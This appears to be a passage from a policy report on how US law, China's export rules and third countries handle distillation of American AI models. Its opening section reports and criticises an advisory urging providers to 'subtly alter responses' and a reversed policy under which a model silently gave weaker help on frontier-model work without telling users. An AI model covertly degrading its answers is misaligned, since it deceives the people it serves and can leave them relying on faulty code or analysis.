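The September advisory also recommends that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller gains less from them. This is one of three immediate actions it lists for the companies.

Secretly making answers worse is riskier for honest users than refusing to answer. A wrongly blocked customer knows something has gone wrong and can complain or use another model. Customers who don't know their answers have been made worse may put faulty code into a product or rely on a bad analysis. In the earlier example, this could happen to 1,000 honest customers.

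Distillers may also be more likely than honest users to notice deliberate errors. The same advisory says the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting such countermeasures. An ordinary customer usually trusts the provider and has no reason to test for them.

Anthropic has already faced objections to a similar practice. In June 2026 it announced that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. The policy was meant to slow frontier AI development, and Anthropic contrasted it with its safeguards against distillation, which users could see. It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) criticised the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and noted that Anthropic reversed the policy after widespread outrage from researchers.

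## Government penalties used as intellectual-property enforcement

A provider that sues a foreign developer must prove that it owned what the developer took, or that the developer accepted a contract. The US government can often penalise the same developer without proving either. It can stop Americans from supplying the developer, freeze its assets, charge its staff with crimes or tax its country's exports. It has used most of these powers against Chinese companies or people accused of copying American technology, but apparently not yet against anyone for distillation.

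### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the Entity List, but a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. According to BIS's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep it on the list.

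The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a Chinese company to its Entity List without warning the company, publishing the evidence or asking for comments. Suppliers then usually need a licence to sell the company any item covered by the Export Administration Regulations, including ordinary goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. For many listed companies, BIS presumes it will refuse the licence.

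The test does not mention intellectual property. Officials who want to punish copying therefore have to explain why it threatens national security or foreign policy, as they did in 2018 with a Chinese memory-chip maker.

### Micron and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua is a Chinese state-owned company set up to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Only a few companies could make advanced DRAM, and Micron was the only large American one. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Charges Chinese and Taiwanese Companies with Trade Secret Theft*, US prosecutors alleged that Jinhua and UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, agreed to develop the technology together and then recruited three former Micron employees. Prosecutors accused the three of stealing Micron's trade secrets.

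Micron sued Jinhua and UMC in California in 2017. A counter-suit in China led to an order blocking Micron's sales there, according to WorldECR (2018), a trade publication on export controls.

A grand jury in San Francisco secretly indicted Jinhua, UMC and three individuals on 27 September 2018. BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October, and prosecutors made the indictment public two days later. The Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) says the government also filed a civil suit that day. The government asked the court to stop any further transfer of the secrets and to keep products made with them out of the United States.

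The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) says Jinhua was close to completing substantial DRAM production capacity. "In light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", it says, this production threatened the long-term survival of American companies that supplied parts for military systems. Micron could have made nearly the same complaint in a trade-secret suit, since it feared losing customers to a competitor using Micron's designs. But Commerce did not accuse Jinhua of theft when it announced the listing. It only had to consider it likely that the technology was American, and did not have to say who owned it or how Jinhua had obtained it.

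The listing disrupted Jinhua more in a few days than Micron's suit had in almost a year. Jinhua's factory relied on American machines and on the engineers who installed and maintained them. The equipment suppliers withdrew their staff, UMC suspended its work on the project, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled.

The court cases took years. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to criminal trade secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and promised to help prosecute Jinhua, according to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. Micron announced a global settlement with Jinhua in December 2023, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

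Prosecutors continued the case against Jinhua, and in February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney found the company not guilty. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that she concluded prosecutors had failed to prove Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. UMC's guilty plea had not established Jinhua's guilt, because a company can receive stolen designs from a partner without taking part in the theft or knowing about it.

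### Reasonable cause and reasonable doubt

The committee penalised Jinhua more than five years before a court acquitted it. Prosecutors needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict the company, using evidence that its lawyers could challenge. The committee needed far less, only "specific and articulable facts", a phrase US courts also use for the level of suspicion that lets police briefly stop someone in the street.

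The committee was estimating what Jinhua might do, whereas Judge Chesney had to decide what it had already done. The acquittal therefore does not prove that the listing was a mistake, and it did not by itself take Jinhua off the list.

A government has good reason to want a lower standard of proof when it is trying to prevent harm. If BIS had waited five years for the verdict, Jinhua could have sold memory chips in the meantime. But if the committee was wrong, an innocent company lost its American suppliers for those five years and had no right to compensation.

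Listing a company for distillation would be harder to justify as a substitute for an intellectual-property remedy than listing Jinhua was. Nobody doubted that confidential memory-chip designs could be trade secrets, so the Jinhua dispute was mainly about who had done what. With distillation, officials might prove every fact they allege and still show only a breach of contract and the use of false accounts.

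Courts can enforce some minimum standard of evidence. In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from designating Xiaomi a Chinese military company. The designation would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares, and the Pentagon had relied heavily on the company's investment in AI and 5G and on an award to its founder. A company on the Entity List would have a harder time challenging its listing, because BIS is exempt from much of the court review that Xiaomi used.

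### Freezing a company's assets

IEEPA lets the president block a foreign company's property after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The Treasury normally chooses the targets. Americans must freeze any of the company's property they hold and stop doing business with it. Many foreign banks also avoid the company because they need American banks to process dollar payments.

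Treasury blocking sanctions are usually a much heavier penalty than the Entity List, which restricts what others can supply to a company but not what they can buy from it. They also reach further through a corporate group, because the Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027. For now, BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to cover.

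A 2015 executive order issued under IEEPA already covers some copying. It allows the Treasury to block the property of people who steal trade secrets by hacking, and of foreign companies that knowingly use those secrets for commercial gain. A laboratory that bought an American provider's stolen weights from a hacker would fit this description well, but a distiller would fit it less well because ordinary model answers probably contain no trade secrets. The order also mentions the misappropriation of "economic resources", and the Treasury could try to argue that this term includes a provider's computing power or its investment in a model.

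The president could avoid this argument by declaring an emergency over distillation and issuing a new order. IEEPA does not require anyone to have infringed an intellectual-property right. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and building towards a dedicated sanctions programme, with full blocking of the laboratories held in reserve. It also notes that the evidence behind Entity List and sanctions decisions is often classified, so the decisions are hard to overturn and the public cannot judge them.

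The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, is narrower. It requires the president to identify foreign individuals and companies that have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Unless a waiver is in the national interest, the president must then impose at least five penalties on each company identified, from a list that includes blocking its property and restricting exports to it.

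The government first used this act in February 2026, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor by an employee. The case gives little guidance on distillation because the employee had taken secret files. Sokhansanj warns that if officials defined distillation as trade secret theft to use the act, courts might eventually adopt the same definition in private suits. Providers would then gain a new property right without any public debate.

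### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president directly or indirectly ban the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, and broadened it in 1994. It now applies regardless of format or means of transmission, and its listed examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

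If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, an American company could argue that it may still download Moonshot's published weights without paying for them, because IEEPA exempts informational materials and the weights are information in a file, much like the contents of a CD-ROM. Two federal judges read this exemption broadly in 2020, when they stopped the Commerce Department from using IEEPA against TikTok, whose users exchange videos and other informational material. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok that does not depend on IEEPA.

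The government could reply that weights are a working part of a machine and that its sanctions rules already deny the exemption to some software. But the main such rule covers exports of software subject to the EAR. This file would be imported into the United States, and the EAR exclude published weights anyway. The American company therefore has a fairly good argument, though no court appears to have ruled on model weights.

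Using Moonshot's API would be harder to defend. In the Treasury's view, the exemption covers only material that already exists in finished form when the parties make their deal, and does not cover services, but a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. The customer could object that the statute contains no such condition, and since 2024 US courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. But the customer would also be paying a blocked company for the use of its computers, which looks much more like buying a service than buying a book.

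The exemption might also matter when a Chinese laboratory obtains answers from an American provider. The providers already refuse to serve these laboratories, so a sanctions order would mainly change who gets punished when a laboratory evades the refusal. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on Americans who break sanctions without knowing it. If it blocked Alibaba, and Alibaba then used a reseller's false accounts to reach Claude, Anthropic could be both the victim of the scheme and liable for a sanctions violation. Anthropic might then have to argue that its answers are informational materials, which would also help the distillers.

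The statute behind the EAR has a similar limit, which is why Legion LegalTech could invoke the exemption against the June 2026 order on Fable 5.

### Linwei Ding and the reach of criminal law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. It covers acts abroad if some step in the crime took place in the United States. Prosecutors have to prove to a jury or judge that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took it.

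One example is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer in California. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied to his personal account more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres. Meanwhile, he became involved with two Chinese technology companies without telling Google.

A grand jury first indicted a former Google engineer in March 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a new indictment in February 2025 described seven categories of trade secrets. It charged him with one count of economic espionage and one count of trade secret theft for each category, fourteen counts in all. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

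Ding had copied identifiable secret documents, Google's systems held evidence of the copying, and the FBI could find him at home in California. But if an engineer in Beijing collected answers through a reseller, prosecutors could not easily describe the secret and would have to connect the engineer to the accounts, and China would not hand the engineer over. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial.

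Companies are difficult to prosecute for other reasons. The United States has convicted many individuals of stealing secrets for China but has rarely put a Chinese company on trial, according to the South China Morning Post. Jinhua stood trial and was acquitted. The case came from the Justice Department's now-closed "China Initiative", a programme against economic espionage, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024).

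In distillation cases, prosecutors would have a better chance with the CFAA, which does not require a trade secret, at least against someone who returned under a false name after a ban. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, thinks the large campaigns probably violated the CFAA but that charges against people in China are often unenforceable. Such charges can still stop a named engineer from travelling to the United States or to countries that extradite suspects there. Charges would have more effect on a reseller based in one of those countries.

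### Import bans and tariffs

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the US International Trade Commission, an independent agency, ban imports that infringe American intellectual property or involve other unfair competition. A company normally starts the case by filing a complaint. The ordinary civil standard of proof applies, and in a trade secret case the company must also show harm to an American industry. The company cannot win damages, but the customs service enforces the ban at the border, so the company does not have to collect a judgment in China. The president has 60 days to cancel the ban on policy grounds.

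The US International Trade Commission can act even if the whole theft happened abroad. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a Chinese manufacturer had obtained an American company's secret process for making railway wheels. It did so by hiring staff from a factory in China that used the process under licence. A federal appeals court upheld the commission's ban on importing the wheels.

In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the same court held that the commission has authority only over physical articles, which do not include digital files sent over the internet. This makes Section 337 nearly useless against a downloaded model. A provider could ask the commission to ban imports of Chinese robots that contain its stolen weights, but not downloads of the same weights. If the robots contained a distilled model instead, the provider would also need to identify a misappropriated trade secret or some other unfair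 act.

Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can impose tariffs when a foreign government's policies or practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. The Trade Representative first investigates, usually for up to a year. In 2018, the Trump administration used Section 301 to impose tariffs on Chinese goods after finding that China forced foreign companies to transfer technology and supported hacking for commercial secrets. The tariffs eventually covered goods worth more than $300 billion a year. A president who wants to impose tariffs in response to copying now has to use a statute like this one, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

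Section 301 concerns the conduct of governments, and there is little public evidence that Beijing directs distillation. Even the September 2026 advisory says only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns. The Trade Representative might argue that China's failure to stop them is itself an unreasonable practice. But the tariffs would apply to goods such as furniture and batteries, and would miss Moonshot's models because they don't enter the country through customs.

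| Power | Who decides | What they have to establish | Effect on a company in China | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Committee of government departments | Reasonable cause to see a risk to security or foreign policy | Loses most supplies covered by the EAR | Jinhua, 2018 |
| IEEPA | President, then usually the Treasury | A declared emergency, and facts that fit the order | Frozen assets; loss of American business and often of foreign banks | Hackers and companies that help them |
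| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | President | Knowing part in, or benefit from, a significant trade secret theft | At least five penalties from a list | First used in 2026, against a Russian broker |
| Economic Espionage Act | Prosecutors, then a jury or judge | Trade secret theft, beyond reasonable doubt | Fines if a court can collect them; staff risk arrest abroad | UMC pleaded guilty; Jinhua acquitted; Ding convicted |
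| CFAA | Prosecutors, then a jury or judge | Unauthorised access, beyond reasonable doubt | Staff risk arrest abroad | Military officers charged in 2014, never tried |
| Section 337 | International Trade Commission | Infringement or unfair competition, more likely than not | Customs stops physical products, not downloads | Railway wheels, 2011 |
| Section 301 | US Trade Representative | Unreasonable or discriminatory conduct by a government | Tariffs on its country's goods | Tariffs on China since 2018 |

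### The April memorandum and what followed

The White House first set out a government response to distillation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 from Michael Kratsios to the heads of government departments. Kratsios, who later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, according to Asia Times. But he called the legitimate use of distillation to produce smaller open models "a vital part" of a competitive AI industry, according to Sokhansanj.

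The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, and working with them on better defences. Its only commitment on penalties is to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". The memorandum appeared three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to The Next Web. The day after it appeared, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

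*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the US think tank IAPS, called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable and for a policy linking distillation to access to advanced chips. The September advisory named companies but did not penalise them. According to AFCEA, a defence-technology association, the advisory says the companies' methods violate the providers' terms of service, an accusation of breach of contract.

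By mid-October, the government had not listed any company for distillation, according to Zhou. In late November, BIS added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say any of them had done so. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue every legal option.

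Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign. There is no public evidence that the accusation influenced the listing, but the case shows how BIS could penalise a distiller without deciding whether distillation is unlawful. Companies that distil American models often want American chips too, and a listing over chips has a much stronger legal basis.

BIS had also been using the Entity List very little. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made none between October 2025 and late June 2026. The lack of listings for distillation in the first half of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how officials viewed distillation.

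### Whether a listing would change anything

Just Security argues that private defences cannot change the behaviour of Chinese laboratories, because distillation has large benefits and almost no downside for them. It recommends keeping penalties optional so that officials can bargain. A laboratory that closed its false accounts and made verifiable commitments might avoid a listing, while one that refused would face increasingly harsh measures. Officials can already make such listings, and H.R. 8283, a pending bill, would require them to consider doing so.

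Maldonado objects that Chinese laboratories may come to accept listings and sanctions as a normal part of doing business. The laboratories have already lost much of what a listing would take away, because the headquarters test and the remote-access rule restrict their access to advanced chips.

Z.AI's experience supports this objection. BIS put the company, then usually known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military with AI. A year later it went public in Hong Kong. It has kept releasing models and is among the companies Anthropic reported for distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Z.AI might have grown faster without the listing, but the listing did not stop it from distilling.

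A listing also does not make distillation itself illegal, because BIS has traditionally held that using a model through an API is not an export. A listed company would need false accounts to access Claude, as it did before the listing.

A listing would still hurt some companies. An unlisted Chinese developer that applies for Nvidia's H200 chips gets a case-by-case review, whereas a listed one would probably face a presumption of denial. Listed companies also need licences for ordinary American equipment and commercial software. Alibaba, with its large cloud business, would lose more than a small laboratory that rents its computing power and uses free software. The threat of a listing may therefore work best on the companies that do the most business with American companies, but listing them would also cost American suppliers the most.

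Blocking sanctions would be harder for their targets to ignore, but would do more damage in the United States. Just Security accepts that they would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open models. It recommends giving those firms time to adjust and licences for harmless dealings. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

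Even a ruinous penalty would come too late to stop others from using a model whose weights the laboratory had already published. Other Chinese developers could train their own models on its answers without ever opening an account with an American provider, and officials would need separate grounds to penalise each of them.

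## How China and third countries respond

China's government regards distillation as normal practice and has promised to retaliate if the United States punishes Chinese companies for it. It also controls exports of its own technology, and in October 2026 it proposed adding the most capable AI models to the list of controlled technologies. Countries that host data centres for Chinese customers have to decide how far they will enforce the American rules.

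### Distillation as standard practice

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded within a day to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said the accusations had no legal basis. The spokesperson accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly in computing power and data, and said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

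The ministry has a fair legal point, since neither copyright nor trade-secret law clearly protects a model's answers. Its charge of double standards is less convincing. It noted that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, but anyone could download those models. The US government objects mainly to the use of false accounts and the evasion of blocks, and Xinhua reports no reply from the ministry on either.

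Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual-property (IP) theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting against IP theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments. China could act against IP theft by prosecuting people who steal model weights, without restricting distillation.

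In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing, with guidance that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation. Factories often need a small, cheap model that does one job well, and the larger model it learns from can just as easily be Chinese. Reuters reports that government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. The policy is therefore weak evidence that Beijing directs the campaigns to distil them, though it gives regulators a reason not to restrict distillation.

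The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on more advanced providers.

### China's technology-export catalogue

China controls exports of know-how through a catalogue kept by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* translates MOFCOM's explanation of how the catalogue works. Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited category, and exporting one in the restricted category requires a licence. Companies may export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract.

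The catalogue also protects industries in which China leads. According to the translator's note to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 was a sign of China's confidence that it is ahead in them. In 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added technology for personalised recommendations, so any sale that included TikTok's algorithm needed the Chinese government's approval.

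In mid-2026, Chinese officials considered much stricter controls on AI. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), describes meetings between the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. According to people familiar with the talks, participants discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

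### The October 2026 draft

The ministries' published proposal was milder. On 16 October they proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. The additions are not final, but companies already have to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires registration when a company sells the technology abroad or licenses it for use there, or when the technology's owner comes under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

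Exporters must decide for themselves whether they need to register, China's Ministry of Commerce says in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (ifeng, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports thresholds given by a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Developers of large models can count operations and parameters, but they may find the capability threshold difficult to apply because there is no agreed ranking. A model could also drop out of the top ten when a foreign rival releases a better one.

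The first threshold matches the one in the cancelled US control on weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which exceeds the second threshold, but the draft excludes technology that is already public.

The form in which a model goes abroad matters as much as its size. The table shows how the draft would treat a model in the restricted category, based on the ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

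| What the developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers through an API, app, website or online software service | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Export; licence required |

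China and the United States therefore treat API access similarly, since BIS has traditionally not considered it an export either. An American company could distil a Chinese model through its API without anyone needing a Chinese export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), also a Reuters report, suggests that the exclusion could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors more sensitive transfers.

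The draft's treatment of foreign data centres may cause more trouble for Chinese developers. A laboratory that sends a restricted model from Beijing to rented servers in Malaysia appears to be exporting it, and the ministry's example of a lower-risk case is a company's own cloud. The laboratory might then need a Chinese licence for the model, in addition to the American licence that the servers' owner needs for the chips.

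*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) lists technologies that would be banned from export outright. They include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministries would also ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The US government had similar worries about Fable 5 in June. A general-purpose model may be able both to generate malicious code and to find software flaws, and it is unclear whether the ban would then cover the whole model.

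According to Stan, the CCTV-linked account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had confirmed this. If the claim is true, companies are treating registration as permission, although MOFCOM's announcement describes it as a duty to supply information.

### The order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing has also stopped a foreign company from buying Chinese AI technology. Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

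Chinese authorities began investigating soon afterwards, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls this a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal.

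Meta had a commercial reason to obey. Facebook is blocked in China, but Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from Chinese companies advertising to customers elsewhere.

Beijing asserted authority over Manus despite its Singapore address, much as BIS's headquarters test covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chinese authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad broke export control laws, according to The Straits Times' sources. The order does not establish that they did. But the October registration rule expressly covers a change to foreign ownership or control, so a start-up with listed technology would now have to report such a change beforehand.

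### A cloud company between two laws

China can retaliate with export controls of its own. In June 2026, MOFCOM put 10 American entities on its export control list, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, after Washington added Chinese firms to a list of companies linked to China's military. No one in any country may now supply those entities with dual-use items from China, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). A month later, the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, and MOFCOM (2026) listed 14 EU entities the next day.

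Other Chinese laws apply to companies that obey foreign restrictions. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone from carrying out or helping to carry out a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company harmed by a breach can sue for compensation.

MOFCOM also issued blocking rules in 2021 to counter foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company affected by such a law must report it within 30 days, and the ministry can then forbid compliance with it. Anyone bound by that order who obeys the foreign law can be sued for the resulting losses, unless the ministry grants an exemption.

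Suppose an American cloud company has a subsidiary in Shanghai and a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In mid-2026 the subsidiary agreed to let a Beijing laboratory use 500 B300 chips at the data centre for two years. At about 54,000 TPP each, the chips total 27 million TPP, so under the remote-access rule the company needs a BIS licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. If BIS refuses, the company can keep serving the laboratory only by cutting the number of chips to 222.

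The laboratory loses 278 chips. Replacing them would cost about $17.5 million a year at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, if replacements were available. The laboratory sues the subsidiary in Shanghai for the extra cost and for the delay to its next model.

The subsidiary would argue that its contract allows it to suspend service when the law requires. It might add that the US rule is an ordinary export control rather than a sanction. A Chinese court may not agree, because the rule singles out companies by where they are headquartered. MOFCOM took a broad view of Article 12 in May 2025, after BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate the EAR. The ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

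If the cloud company keeps all 500 chips running instead, it risks criminal charges in the United States, a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and the loss of its right to export. Most American companies would therefore obey BIS and defend the suit in Shanghai. They could reduce their risk in the suit by writing an export-control clause into the contract and offering the laboratory the 222 chips it is still allowed to have.

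The blocking rules fit this situation better if an independent Malaysian company owns the data centre, because the American rule then interferes with trade between China and a third country. But a Malaysian operator with no assets in China has little to fear from a Chinese court. Chinese and American threats both work best on companies that do business in the country making the threat.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

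Malaysia has its own rule against diversion. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act and must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. The rule covers chips that leave Malaysia but does not restrict who may use chips inside the country over a network, so a data centre in Johor that serves Alibaba may break the American rule without breaking Malaysia's.

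In February 2025 the Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies using their connection with Singapore to evade them. Companies often place orders through Singapore without sending the goods there. Nvidia billed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore at the time, but Tan said physical deliveries to the country accounted for around 1%.

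Later that month, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused the men of lying to the suppliers about who would receive the servers, which meant the prosecution did not have to prove a breach of the EAR. Singapore could in principle take the same approach to a local reseller that lies to an American provider to open accounts.

Thailand has a 2019 law on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction, but it does not appear to require permits specifically for AI chips or to limit remote use. So even if Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand, as Kratsios alleges, that would not necessarily mean anyone broke Thai law. All three countries want data-centre investment, and they would lose Chinese customers if they fully enforced the American rules. But they also need American chips, which the United States has made harder to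 import by adding licence requirements for all three.

### The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan

None of America's main allies appears to have a specific export control on model weights. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation treats sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export, but its control list has no entry for weights. British and Japanese rules are similar. All three systems let officials require a licence for unlisted items in some cases, notably when the items could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Outside those cases, a laboratory in Paris could probably send weights to a Chinese company without a licence.

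The EU's AI Act addresses theft instead, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Chinese draft. These providers may still sell or publish the weights.

The allies also appear to have no counterpart to the remote-access rule, so a data centre in Frankfurt may need BIS's permission to serve a Chinese laboratory even if German authorities do not object.

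Private law mostly governs distillation in these countries too, but two of them offer providers legal protection that US law does not. British copyright law protects works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Both the provider and the user who wrote the prompt could claim to have made those arrangements. In December 2024, the British government consulted on abolishing this protection. Even if the protection survives, it does not cover copying in China.

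Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects some data that is not secret. The owner must have accumulated a significant amount of it, control access electronically and supply it to selected customers as a business. Taking such data by fraud is unlawful, which would suit a case about false accounts. But a model generates each answer on request, so a provider may not have accumulated the answers in the sense the law requires.

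### Why a trade complaint is a weak route

The United States could complain to the World Trade Organization that China fails to protect American companies' secrets. Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement requires members to let owners of undisclosed information stop others from acquiring or using it "contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote defines that phrase to include breach of contract and inducing someone else to breach one. The definition also covers third parties who knew of such practices or were grossly negligent in not knowing.

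A US complaint about ordinary model answers under Article 39 of TRIPS would run into the same problem as a trade-secret suit in California, because the article sets essentially the same test for a protected secret as US and EU law. That is true even though its wording seems at first to describe a developer that buys answers from a reseller using false accounts. Stolen weights would qualify as a protected secret, but China already has a law against stealing trade secrets. Washington would have to show that Chinese law or the Chinese courts fall short of the treaty, because one company's misconduct is not in itself a breach by China. A failure to prosecute distillers would not be enough to show this, since TRIPS requires criminal penalties only for certain trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy.

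China could also invoke the security exception in Article 73, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2020 a WTO panel applied this exception in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations. The panel found that the exception covered Saudi measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because that failure had no real connection with the security interests Saudi Arabia claimed.

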